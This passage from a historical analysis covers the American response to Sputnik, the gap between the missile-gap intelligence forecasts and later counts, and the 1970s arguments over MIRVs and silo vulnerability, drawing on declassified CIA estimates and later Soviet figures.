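Later in November Eisenhower moved his science advisers into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Early in 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, or ARPA, to pursue new military technology. That summer Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA. The National Defense Education Act of the same year paid for school laboratories and textbooks and gave loans to students. Lehman credits the act with the greatest increase in scientific and technical expertise in American history. Over the next few years the United States built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, radars of the kind the panel had asked for.

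Senator William Proxmire's committee published the Gaither Report in 1976 and judged that the report had no immediate effect on strategic programmes beyond a slight rise in defence spending. That judgement is hard to reconcile with the Polaris programme, although Sputnik may have influenced Polaris more than the Gaither panel did.

The Navy had begun work on a ship-launched missile in 1955, and Polaris became an official programme in December 1956. According to *The Polaris program*, a history by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designed the warhead, the first missiles were due in 1963 and the full force in 1965. About three months after Sputnik, the Pentagon decided to speed up the programme. The Navy took an attack submarine that was already under construction, cut it in two and inserted a section with sixteen missile tubes. The submarine fired its first test missile from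 under water on 20 July 1960, and the Navy had two missile submarines on patrol by the end of the year.

Lehman says that this took two years, while a new submarine design would have taken at least seven and arrived in 1965. Counting from the Pentagon's decision, it took almost three. The first missiles had been planned for 1963, so the change of plan saved roughly three years, not the five that Lehman's figures imply. The saving was still important because submarines hidden at sea could survive an attack that destroyed every bomber base. The Soviet Union deployed its first few R-7s only around the beginning of 1960, and the United States fielded its submarines soon after the start of the period that the Gaither panel expected to be most dangerous.

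Lehman also measures the response by the growth of the American nuclear stockpile, from 5,543 weapons in 1957 to 31,255 in 1967. Both figures match declassified US government totals, which also show about 1,200 weapons in 1953. The stockpile therefore more than quadrupled in the four years before Sputnik, then grew between five- and sixfold over the next ten. Lehman thinks that Sputnik and later Soviet space flights influenced President Kennedy and so led to the largest nuclear build-up in history, but the stockpile had reached about 18,600 by 1960, so more than half the increase came before Kennedy took office.

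Much of that growth had been under way for years. Between 1950 and 1952, President Truman had ordered most of the plants that produced the nuclear material. The total also includes bombs and battlefield weapons as well as missile warheads, and many of those weapons had nothing to do with Soviet ICBMs. The missile plans from before Sputnik are a better baseline. They already included 80 ICBMs and six Polaris submarines, so only the additional missiles and the accelerated schedule can count as a response to Sputnik.

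Lehman links the fear of missiles to a 1958 international conference on preventing surprise attack and to pressure for the nuclear test moratorium that began the same year. Eisenhower also wrote to the Soviet leaders to propose cooperation in space. They refused, demanding that the United States first remove its nuclear weapons from Turkey.

### Did Sputnik make the Soviet Union bolder?

Lehman believes it did. He thinks Soviet leaders' sense that events were going their way perhaps made the 1961 Berlin crisis and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis more likely. Eisenhower thought the balance had not changed. He told his cabinet, "We can still destroy Russia. We know it."

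Both could be right, because Soviet leaders could have expected more concessions from a worried West while knowing that a nuclear war would ruin them. In Fearon's model, the cost of war would have stayed as high as before, but each side's beliefs about what the other would concede might have changed.

John Foster Dulles gave the council a reason to doubt that the Soviets would grow bolder as the military balance shifted in their favor. He said the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when the United States was more powerful than it had ever been in peacetime. Since then, he said, the Soviet Union had made no appreciable gains, despite its new nuclear forces. Dulles was arguing against spending too much on weapons and shelters, and he spoke only a month after Sputnik, too early to see what the Soviets would do next.

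Americans disagreed about why the Soviets launched Sputnik when and how they did. Quarles told the council there was clear evidence that the Soviets had set out to be first. Lehman adds that the R-7's test record was so patchy that its engineers replaced a much heavier satellite with a small, hurriedly built one. Allen Dulles called the launch part of a propaganda campaign aimed partly at the Middle East, whereas Lehman says Moscow was slow to comment and built its campaign on the excitement it saw in the West.

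American minutes and polls are good evidence of what alarmed Americans, and budgets show what they paid for in response. These records are only weak evidence of whether Sputnik made Khrushchev more willing to threaten West Berlin or send missiles to Cuba. That depends on what he believed about his own missiles and American resolve, and evidence of those beliefs has to come from Soviet sources.

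## Missile gap estimates compared with later counts

In mid-1961 the Soviet Union had four launchers that could fire an ICBM at the United States. In February 1960 American intelligence agencies had forecast that it would have 140 to 200 by then. Their forecasts were for specific dates, so the error can be measured year by year.

The forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, secret reports that the director of central intelligence submitted on behalf of the CIA, the State Department and the armed services. An agency that disagreed could add its own figures in a footnote.

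### The forecasts and the count

Sputnik led analysts to expect the first Soviet ICBM unit sooner. They had thought it would be ready in 1960 or 1961, but by December 1957 they expected it between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to a CIA briefing paper from that month, *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*.

The full estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), defined this first capability as up to ten prototype missiles with trained crews. The agencies thought the Soviet Union could probably have 100 missiles about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. They wrote that the figure of 500 was arbitrary and that they had no evidence of a Soviet plan to build that many. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (August 1958) moved the dates back by about six months and repeated the caution.

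The agencies began counting missiles on launchers in February 1960, in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, because a missile in storage cannot take part in a first salvo. By August they could no longer agree on a range. The CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three possible Soviet programmes, and each agency backed the one it found most likely. In September 1961, the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 missiles on launchers.

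Most of the figures in the table below come from these documents. The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 are from the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June 1961 forecasts and the later counts are from an internal history by CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

| Date of estimate | Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
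|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | All (missiles) | up to 500 | 500 | – |
| August 1958 | All (missiles) | up to 500 | up to 500 | – |
| February 1960 | Joint range | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Army and Navy | about 140 | – | – |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | – | 400 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | – | 200 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | – | 700 |
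| June 1961 | Joint range | 50–100 | 100–200 | 150–300 |
| June 1961 | State Department | 75–125 | 150–300 | 200–450 |
| June 1961 | Army and Navy | "a few" | 50–100 | 100–200 |
| June 1961 | Air Force | at least 120 | 300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | Joint range | 10–25 | – | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 100 | about 250 |
| **Later count** | | **4** | **38** | **91** |

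The joint forecast of February 1960 was between 35 and 50 times too high for mid-1961. The Army and Navy made the closest forecast in 1960, but their figure of 50 was still twelve times the real number. (The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird also reprint, attributes the figure of 50 to the February estimate, but the Army and Navy still expected about 140 at that point.) In September 1961 the agencies still overestimated the current number, but their forecast for mid-1963 was right.

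The later counts are American and come from analysis of the whole Soviet programme during the 1960s. Some also include launch pads at the Soviet test range, bringing the 1961 total to six, which hardly changes the comparison.

The United States deployed its first ICBM unit in 1959, before the Soviet Union had deployed any, so the period of vulnerability that the Gaither panel had predicted for the early 1960s did not occur in the way it feared. By 1961, the missile gap favoured the United States.

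### Why the forecasts were too high

The early figures were estimates of what Soviet factories could produce, but readers took them as forecasts of what the Soviet Union would do. Kaplan thinks that even the number 500 came from an earlier estimate of bombers. At an air display in 1955, according to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets seem to have flown the same ten bombers past the stand more than once. American analysts began to predict a huge bomber fleet, and by 1956 they expected as many as 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. When the bombers failed to appear, Kaplan argues, Air Force intelligence applied the same number to missiles. The matching figures give his account some support, but it is hard to prove because the 1957 estimate does not include the reasoning behind its figure.

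In 1960 the agencies tried to estimate Soviet intentions instead. They had no access to Soviet plans, so they calculated how many missiles it would take to destroy American bomber bases and estimated how close to that number Soviet leaders would come. The secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, told Congress about the new method, and Democratic senators suspected the administration of adopting it to hide the danger.

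The new method was also flawed because it assumed that the Soviets would want to deploy the missile they had. The R-7, which had launched Sputnik, was enormous and used super-cooled fuel that crews could not leave in the tanks for long. In September 1961 the agencies concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few R-7s and wait for a smaller missile. American analysts had seen the R-7 succeed in repeated tests and had little evidence that it would make a poor weapon.

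The CIA's evidence against a large Soviet ICBM force consisted of things it had failed to find. In August 1958 the CIA told Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas ICBM, that the Soviets had fired only six ICBMs. His company reckoned that a missile needed at least twenty tests before it was ready. Lanphier reasoned that if the Soviets were about to deploy 100, they must have run more tests than the CIA knew of. The same facts also fit the simpler conclusion that the forecast of 100 was wrong, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, and his staff hesitantly came to accept it over the following months.

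The search for launch sites was also difficult because U-2 spy planes had photographed the main test ranges but little of the territory where missiles might be. Eisenhower had also stopped the flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected sites. It confirmed one, the known test range, and judged four others possible. One analyst estimated that a 500-missile programme would need up to half a million construction workers, but there was no sign of them.

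The Air Force argued that the missiles were in places nobody had photographed. In a footnote to the CIA estimate of August 1960, Army intelligence objected that dismissing negative evidence as insufficient "leads to unrealistic over-estimation". Howard Stoertz, who had worked on the estimates, admitted in a later review, included in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), that the estimators had refused to treat the lack of evidence as evidence of a lack of missiles.

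How much should an empty photograph have counted? Suppose the Soviets had 160 launchers in groups of eight, the size the agencies later assumed, and had scattered the 20 groups at random over the likely areas. A search of a tenth of those areas would miss all 20 about 12 per cent of the time. A search of half would miss them all about once in a million times. The U-2's limited coverage was thus weak evidence against a large force, but it was still evidence. (Real sites were not scattered at random. The agencies expected them near railways, which should have made the search easier.)

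The armed services also had money at stake. A large Soviet force would justify a large American bomber and missile force, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for funds, gave lower figures. Strategic Air Command's intelligence officers made the most extreme claims, telling audiences that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barns and medieval monasteries. Self-interest can't fully explain the estimates, however, because the CIA had no missiles to buy and its forecast was still closer to the Air Force's than to the Army's. The Army and Navy forecasts, which some officials dismissed as budget politics, were the best available.

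Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. On 5 February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, according to Parkinson and Potter. The claim had some support, since the satellites had shown that the rocket worked, and Soviet secrecy prevented anyone from checking how many there were. Its acceptance therefore does not necessarily contradict Fearon's argument that unsupported talk should not persuade anyone.

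### How photographs and a spy corrected them

On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers's U-2 on its way to photograph suspected missile sites, including Plesetsk in northern Russia. U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended, and the August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes.

That same month an American satellite called Corona returned its first usable film, which covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together, though less sharply. A second successful mission, in December, photographed the site at Plesetsk. Analysts then learned to recognise missile bases from above by comparing suspected sites with launch areas at the test range, which looked much the same. In June and July 1961 they identified two ICBM complexes and struck many suspected sites off the list. By September they judged they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviets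 were most likely to put ICBMs.

Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, began meeting British and American officers in April 1961. He told them that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force was practically nonexistent, though he warned that the Soviets would eventually have many missiles. His word alone did not settle the matter, but it undermined the assumption that the Soviets were deploying the R-7 widely. So did the news that a second, quite different missile had exploded on its launch pad in October 1960, killing the commander of the Soviet rocket forces.

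Penkovsky provided evidence about Soviet decisions, and Corona's photographs let analysts test what he said. The Air Force still insisted on an estimate of about 50 launchers. Bird and Bird point out that the agencies had been trying to prove a negative, which they could do only with broad coverage of the country.

After the correction, the agencies' long-range forecasts were still unreliable. The CIA's *NIE 11-8-64* (1964) predicted "some hundreds" of Soviet ICBM launchers by the end of the decade. The Soviet Union passed a thousand in 1969 and had roughly 1,500 by October 1972. Satellites could count the bases under construction, which gave a year or two of warning, but they could not detect plans before construction began.

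### The election and the build-up

John F. Kennedy and other Democrats used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election campaign. Many of them took their figures from Senator Stuart Symington, who had sources in the Air Force and did not know how sharply the agencies disagreed. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what had happened to the bomber gap, and the answer made him doubt the missile gap too. But he would not reveal the U-2 flights to defend himself. Kennedy beat Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president, by about 113,000 votes out of more than 68 million. Almost any issue could have decided an election that close, so the narrow margin is not evidence that the missile gap did.

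In February 1961 Kennedy's secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, told reporters in private that he saw no missile gap. The newspapers printed the story and the White House disowned it, but the build-up went ahead.

Much of the American missile buildup was planned before Kennedy took office. Eisenhower's last plans provided for 19 Polaris submarines with 16 missiles each and 540 Minuteman missiles, a new ICBM that crews could fire within minutes because it burned solid fuel. In March 1961 Kennedy raised the number of submarines to 29. His January 1962 budget, presented four months after the intelligence agencies had corrected their estimate of Soviet missiles, provided for 800 Minutemen. The first ten entered service in late October 1962, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen and 41 Polaris submarines carrying 656 missiles.

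Eisenhower's plans thus already included 844 of the eventual 1,656 missiles, about half. Kennedy and McNamara added the rest, mostly after they knew the Soviet force was tiny. McNamara said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans in 1961. Poor information explains the early orders better than the later ones. McNamara was also resisting an Air Force that wanted several thousand ICBMs, and Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, could not easily settle for Eisenhower's total.

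The scare also changed how American forces operated. *Memorandum From Boggs to Holders of NSC 6013*, a National Security Council paper, said the safety of the land-based force would increasingly depend on warning, airborne bombers, mobility and launchers strengthened against blast. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and practised keeping some in the air. Kennedy increased the share of bombers ready to take off within fifteen minutes from a third to a half. These measures made a surprise attack less attractive however many missiles the Soviets had, and they were the mistaken forecast's most useful result for crisis stability.

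### Khrushchev's bluff, Berlin and Cuba

In November 1958 Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to accept a settlement that would end their rights in West Berlin. American agencies wrote in the CIA's *Main Trends in Soviet Capabilities and Policies, 1960-1965* (1960) that the Soviet Union's escape from strategic inferiority, mainly through its ICBM force, had "emboldened the Soviets to challenge the West on a vital issue like Berlin". The Air Force added that the next 24 months would be very critical, because the Soviets might offer the United States a choice between war and retreat.

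The Soviet Union had no operational ICBMs when Khrushchev issued that ultimatum, and only four launchers when the agencies wrote those words. If missiles made him bolder, he must have expected to have more or thought the West believed he already had them. The bluff gained him little. The NATO allies held together, and the first deadline passed without a settlement. He set another deadline in June 1961, and in August East Germany built the Berlin Wall, which stopped its people from leaving but left the Western garrisons in place.

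The bluff also damaged diplomacy. The Soviets shot down a U-2 sent to look for missiles that mostly did not exist, and two weeks later Khrushchev used the incident to break up a summit meeting in Paris.

The agencies' corrected figures showed that the United States had a temporary advantage. On 5 September 1961, the White House aide Carl Kaysen wrote in *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* that, with an hour's warning, the United States could send nearly 900 bombers and missiles carrying almost 1,500 nuclear weapons. He criticised the existing war plan as unsuited to the Berlin crisis and sketched a smaller first strike against Soviet long-range forces.

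Kennedy did not attack. The Soviet Union still had bombers, missile submarines and 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of America's European allies. Even its few ICBMs gravely threatened some American cities. In Fearon's model, the balance was far better for the United States than its leaders had thought, but the cost of war, *c*, was still enormous.

The administration decided to make the news public instead. The columnist Joseph Alsop printed the main finding on 25 September, four days after the agencies approved it. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, told businessmen in Virginia that the United States could hit back after a surprise attack with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in striking first. Khrushchev had withdrawn his Berlin deadline on 17 October, after Alsop's column but before Gilpatric's speech.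 American and Soviet diplomats had also been discussing Berlin since September, so the dates do not show that the disclosures made him withdraw it.

In the 1960s Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, analysts at RAND, argued that the exposure of the Soviet Union's small missile force helped lead Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. While the West believed in a large Soviet force, he could seek political gains without paying for one. After October 1961 he needed real missiles, but the new ICBMs were arriving slowly. He had plenty of medium-range missiles, which could reach the United States if he moved them close enough. The Soviet Union had 38 ICBM launchers in mid-1962 and planned to put 40 launchers in Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of land-based missiles that could hit American territory in a first salvo. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that the missiles would have helped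 to equalise the balance of power.

But in the same memoirs Khrushchev said his main purpose was to defend Cuba. The United States had sponsored an invasion by Cuban exiles in April 1961 and was still trying to overthrow Fidel Castro. The Soviets sent more than 40,000 troops as well as missiles, which fits a plan to defend the island, although the missiles would have needed guards anyway. Khrushchev also resented the American missiles in Turkey and could cite them as a precedent.

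The timing also fits the argument poorly. Khrushchev proposed the deployment in May 1962, seven months after Gilpatric spoke, and he had always known how few missiles he had. According to his son Sergei, the commander of the rocket forces warned him in February 1962 that the newest Soviet ICBM took hours to prepare, while a Minuteman would take minutes. That problem would have existed even if Gilpatric had said nothing. Acton notes that Khrushchev had also learned of American first-strike planning.

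Real Soviet inferiority therefore explains more than embarrassment does, though exposure probably still mattered. On this reading, the false missile gap contributed to the crisis in two ways. It helped to justify the American build-up that Khrushchev was trying to offset, and once it was exposed, he could no longer bluff and could bargain only with weapons he could actually deploy.

In 1963, after the crisis, the two governments set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground and under water. Satellites like Corona later made it possible to limit missile numbers, because each side could count the other's launchers without an inspector on the ground. The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons relied on these satellites.

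### The opposite error in 1949

A decade before overestimating the Soviet missile force, American analysts had underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb program. The first Soviet atomic test, on 29 August 1949, came about ten months before the earliest date in the CIA's July 1948 forecast and almost four years before the most likely date. On 20 September, when American scientists were already examining radioactive dust from the test, the CIA repeated the same dates in a memorandum.

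Analysts had underestimated the Soviet uranium supply and the help Soviet scientists got from spies, above all Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb. With both the bomb and the missiles, the agencies knew very little about the pace of a secret programme, so they relied on their general opinion of Soviet ability, which was low in 1948 and very high after Sputnik.

Past errors also affected whom people trusted. Kaplan reports that Keith Brewer of naval intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded an atomic bomb. His colleagues in other agencies therefore distrusted the Navy's low missile forecasts, even though those forecasts were more accurate.

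The first error left the United States underprepared in 1949, and Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the Soviet test. By 1961, the second error had led the country to prepare too much, and it kept building. If Bas and Coe are right, the earlier mistake also had a benefit, because leaders who thought they had years to spare felt less pressure to attack. The missile gap increased that pressure, since officers and politicians who believed in it thought American security was about to get worse. The president's private doubts, more than the official forecasts, limited the response to spending and alerts.

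## MIRVs and calculations of a first strike

By the end of the 1960s the United States could count Soviet missile silos by satellite, which should have ruled out another missile gap. But satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried or how accurate those warheads were. Warhead numbers and accuracy came to matter more than the number of silos in the 1970s, because both superpowers fitted their missiles with MIRVs, several separately aimed warheads on one missile. American officials and their critics spent much of the decade arguing over how many American missiles would survive a Soviet first strike.

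### How a MIRV works

An ICBM's main rocket burns for three to five minutes. On a MIRVed missile it then falls away from a small manoeuvring stage, which engineers call the bus. The bus carries several reentry vehicles, heat-resistant cones with a warhead inside each. Over the next few minutes, as Bunn and Tsipis explain in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (1983), it adjusts its course to put each cone on the path to its own target. The cones then fall without power or steering and explode about half an hour after launch. (Some earlier missiles also carried several warheads, but could only scatter them around a single target.)

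Nothing corrects a reentry vehicle's course after its release, so small errors add up. The instruments that track the missile's motion are imperfect, and the guidance computer relies on an approximate model of the earth's gravity. Wind and uneven burning of the nose cone push the vehicle further off course. Analysts measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius around a target within which half of the warheads aimed at it will land. An extra hundred metres of error hardly matters in an attack on a city, but it can determine whether an underground silo survives.

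### The arithmetic of a first strike

An attacker would probably aim two warheads at each silo, in case one failed or missed. If each missile carries one warhead, an attack on 1,000 silos takes 2,000 missiles, so the attacker uses two missiles for every one it destroys, even if the attack succeeds completely. The same attack takes only 200 missiles if each carries ten warheads, and the attacker then destroys five missiles for every one it uses.

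In the earlier example of two sides with 400 single-warhead missiles each, the attacker had to fire all 400. With ten warheads per missile, it could aim two warheads at every enemy silo using 80 missiles and keep 320 in reserve.

How many silos would survive depends mostly on accuracy. The chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

LR is the lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would destroy the silo. It depends on the warhead's yield and on how much blast pressure the silo can withstand. *Notes on Firing Theory*, a text from the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives this formula for misses that follow a bell-shaped distribution, equally wide in every direction. If the lethal radius equals the CEP, the chance of destroying the silo is one half, by the definition of CEP.

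Analysts generally thought that an American Minuteman silo could withstand about 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi). According to Bunn and Tsipis, a half-megaton explosion produces that much pressure out to roughly 300 metres. If the CEP is 250 metres, the usual American estimate for the best Soviet missiles around 1980, LR/CEP is 1.2, and the chance that one warhead fails is 0.5 to the power of 1.2 squared, or 0.37. One warhead therefore has a 63 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and two warheads both fail about 14 per cent of the time. If the CEP is 370 metres, one warhead has a 37 per cent chance of destroying the silo, and 40 per cent of silos survive two warheads.

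These results assume that every missile works, that the aim is centred on the silo, that the explosions do not interfere with each other and that the defender does not launch during the attack. The last column of the table relaxes only the first assumption.

| CEP (metres) | Chance that one warhead destroys the silo | Silos surviving two warheads, all missiles work | Silos surviving two warheads, 75% of missiles work |
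|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| 250 | 63% | 14% | 28% |
| 280 | 55% | 20% | 35% |
| 350 | 40% | 36% | 49% |
| 370 | 37% | 40% | 53% |
| 430 | 29% | 51% | 62% |

The owner of the 400 missiles in the example needed 100 to survive. If every attacking missile worked, 54 of the 400 would survive an attack with a CEP of 250 metres, and 161 would survive one with a CEP of 370 metres. An error of 120 metres in an intelligence estimate could therefore make an adequate deterrent look inadequate.

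Accuracy matters far more than explosive power. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so halving the CEP does as much as multiplying the yield by eight. In 1967 Paul Nitze, a senior defence official, told Congress that ten 50-kiloton warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many hardened silos as a single 10-megaton warhead, with a twentieth of the total explosive power.

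### Why the United States built MIRVs

American engineers had most of the technology they needed for MIRVs by 1962. The National Security Archive's *Multiple Independently Targetable Reentry Vehicles (MIRVs)* summarises a declassified official history that identifies two advances. Weapons laboratories had designed thermonuclear warheads small enough for a Minuteman to carry several, and the space programme had built rocket stages that could release several satellites into different orbits. Engineers developed the MIRV bus directly from those stages.

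*The Origin of MIRV* collects testimony against the popular explanation that the United States built MIRVs to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate that planners in 1961 and 1962 found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles, and thought of splitting the payload to cover them all. They realised only later that the same idea would work against defences. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird said that Congress was paying for MIRV research before anyone knew of the Soviet defences around Moscow.

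McNamara used the argument about defences in public, but he also wanted MIRVs because they let him cover more targets while refusing the Air Force's requests for more missiles. The official history lists a better first-strike capability among the expected benefits and records that officials discussed it widely.

In late 1964 the Pentagon decided to develop MIRVs for the Minuteman and a new submarine missile, Poseidon. The Minuteman III, with three warheads, entered service in 1970, and Poseidon followed in 1971. Little of this was secret. McNamara described the technology in an interview with *Life* magazine before the first test flights in 1968, so Soviet leaders had several years' warning. They deployed their first MIRVed ICBM in 1974, four years after the United States, and their first MIRVed submarine missile eight years after Poseidon.

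### How the superpowers failed to ban them

The best opportunity to stop MIRVs came during the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), which began in November 1969. The United States had already flight-tested MIRVs and the Soviet Union had not. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised several administrations, later recalled the American argument that the Soviets would never give up a weapon that only the United States had tested. The Americans also did not want to give up their lead.

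The Nixon administration nevertheless offered a ban, on terms it expected the Soviets to refuse. The terms, which the arms control analyst Michael Krepon describes in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), included inspections at Soviet air defence sites, limits on upgrading air defence missiles and the dismantling of early-warning radars. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that the offer would make the administration look as if it had favoured comprehensive limits. According to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, Kissinger joked to him that the Soviets were very smart to propose banning something only the Americans had.

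Verification was a poor excuse for not banning MIRV flight tests. Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that the US government's own advisory committee thought the United States could monitor such a ban without inspectors on Soviet soil. Without flight tests, the Soviets could not have been confident that their own MIRVs would work.

The administration also had more serious reasons for wanting MIRVs. The Soviets were adding 200 to 300 missiles a year, and Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones. Laird later defended MIRVs as a cheap way to have more warheads left after a Soviet first strike. That argument is sound for submarines, which an attacker has to find first, but much weaker for silos, because one hit can destroy all the warheads on a missile.

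In the roundtable edited by Talmadge and colleagues, Glaser puts more weight on military pressure. The Senate would have to approve any treaty, and the administration thought approval required the military chiefs' support. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, recalled that the armed services of both countries wanted MIRVs. Green replies that thousands of declassified documents contain little sign of the military blocking arms control and repeatedly show civilian leaders making these choices. The two accounts are more compatible than either man acknowledges, because Nixon and Kissinger wanted MIRVs and also expected a hard fight if they gave them up.

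The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze the number of missile launchers but did not limit warheads. Schelling recognised that this made things worse, because each side could keep adding warheads while the number of targets hardly changed. He had warned that low limits on missiles could make a first strike easier, and this came true in an unexpected way.

Kissinger had told Nixon in a July 1970 memorandum that American ICBMs would become vulnerable once the Soviets also had MIRVs. In December 1974, after a summit at Vladivostok set a limit of 1,320 MIRVed land- and sea-based missiles for each side, he told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

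 Krepon finds the regret disingenuous, since Kissinger had described those implications to the president four years earlier.

### The window of vulnerability

American worry about Soviet multiple warheads began before the Soviets had MIRVs. While defending his missile defence plan, Nixon said that the "footprints" of a Soviet multiple warhead happened to match the layout of Minuteman silos, as Time's *Busload of Megatons* reported. Davis and Schilling (1973), in *All You Ever Wanted To Know About MIRV and ICBM Calculations*, explained the methods behind such claims and tried to reconstruct the figures that Wohlstetter and others presented in the 1969 debate.

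The Soviet Union deployed MIRVs quickly. By 1979 it had almost 500 ICBMs with MIRVs, carrying more than 3,000 warheads, while American ICBMs carried about 2,100. American intelligence agencies had at first been fairly calm about the new missiles. In 1974 they thought the missiles had a CEP of about 470 metres at best, and that the Soviets would not seriously threaten American silos until the mid-to-late 1980s.

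In 1976 the government asked a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, to reassess the evidence. Team B argued that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war, and it challenged the agencies' figures on accuracy. Later official estimates put the CEP at about 400 metres. Then, in October 1977, the Soviets began testing improved versions of their missiles. The agencies apparently took these for a generation they had not expected until the early to mid-1980s, and estimated their CEP at 220 to 280 metres.

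This was a surprise in timing, and it greatly changed the forecasts. In the 1978 estimate, a Soviet attack with two warheads per silo would by 1988 leave only about 17 of 1,000 American ICBMs, while about 670 Soviet ICBMs would survive a similar American attack.

Nitze and other critics of arms control built a political argument on these numbers:

- A Soviet strike would destroy most American ICBMs and use only a fraction of the Soviet ones.
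- American submarines and bombers would survive, but they could not promptly destroy the remaining Soviet silos.
- The president could therefore retaliate only against cities, and the Soviets would destroy American cities in return.
- Expecting this, the president might not retaliate at all, and Soviet leaders could press their demands without ever attacking.

The years before new American missiles could arrive were called a "window of vulnerability". The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that a president who had lost the missile silos would not retaliate. American intelligence estimated in 1980 that the forces surviving a Soviet strike could still destroy more than 70 per cent of the Soviet economy by value. A Soviet leader would have had to risk his country on the president regarding some 2,000 nuclear explosions in the United States as a limited attack.

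The argument still helped to justify the MX, an accurate new ICBM with ten warheads, and the Trident II submarine missile. President Carter planned to shuttle the MX among 4,600 shelters in Nevada and Utah so that the Soviets would not know which ones to attack. People there objected, and Reagan dropped the scheme. In April 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos and judged a disarming Soviet attack virtually impossible.

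The plan for the MX shows how MIRVs benefit an attacker. Bunn and Tsipis calculate that 200 Soviet warheads, half of them very large, could destroy 770 of the 1,000 MX warheads, even under conditions that favoured the defender. An attack on the old Minuteman force would use 2,000 warheads to destroy at most 2,100. The United States had bought the MX because its silos were vulnerable, but the new missile would therefore have been a much better target than the missiles it replaced. The Scowcroft Commission partly recognised this, since it also proposed a small mobile missile with a single warhead.

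### What Soviet records showed

Soviet figures became available after the Cold War in the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who had advised the Communist Party's Central Committee on the defence industry. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared them with the American estimates.

| Soviet MIRVed ICBMs | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First generation, from 1974 | 470 metres, later about 400 | 650–700 metres |
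| Improved versions, from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The agencies' estimates were already too pessimistic before Team B, and the panel made them less accurate. The Soviet Union did build missiles with a CEP of 220 metres, but it did not decide to develop them until 1983 and deployed them in 1988. American analysts corrected part of the error themselves in 1985, when they revised their estimate of the CEP of one of the main Soviet missiles from about 220 metres to about 390.

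The Soviet figures may even overstate the missiles' accuracy, because they come from tests over about 6,300 kilometres. American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away, and errors grow with distance.

Podvig put the Soviet data into a simple strike calculation, assuming that silos could withstand 1,500 psi, 85 per cent of missiles worked and warheads did not interfere with one another. On these assumptions, the Soviet force in 1991 had only barely reached the capability that American intelligence had attributed to it ten years earlier.

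Podvig also concludes that the Soviet Union could never have destroyed most of the Minuteman force. This is harder to accept, because with Podvig's assumptions and a CEP of 370 metres, the formula above gives a little under 60 per cent of silos destroyed. That is still far below the 90 per cent that American officials predicted for the mid-1980s, and it would have left more than 400 missiles.

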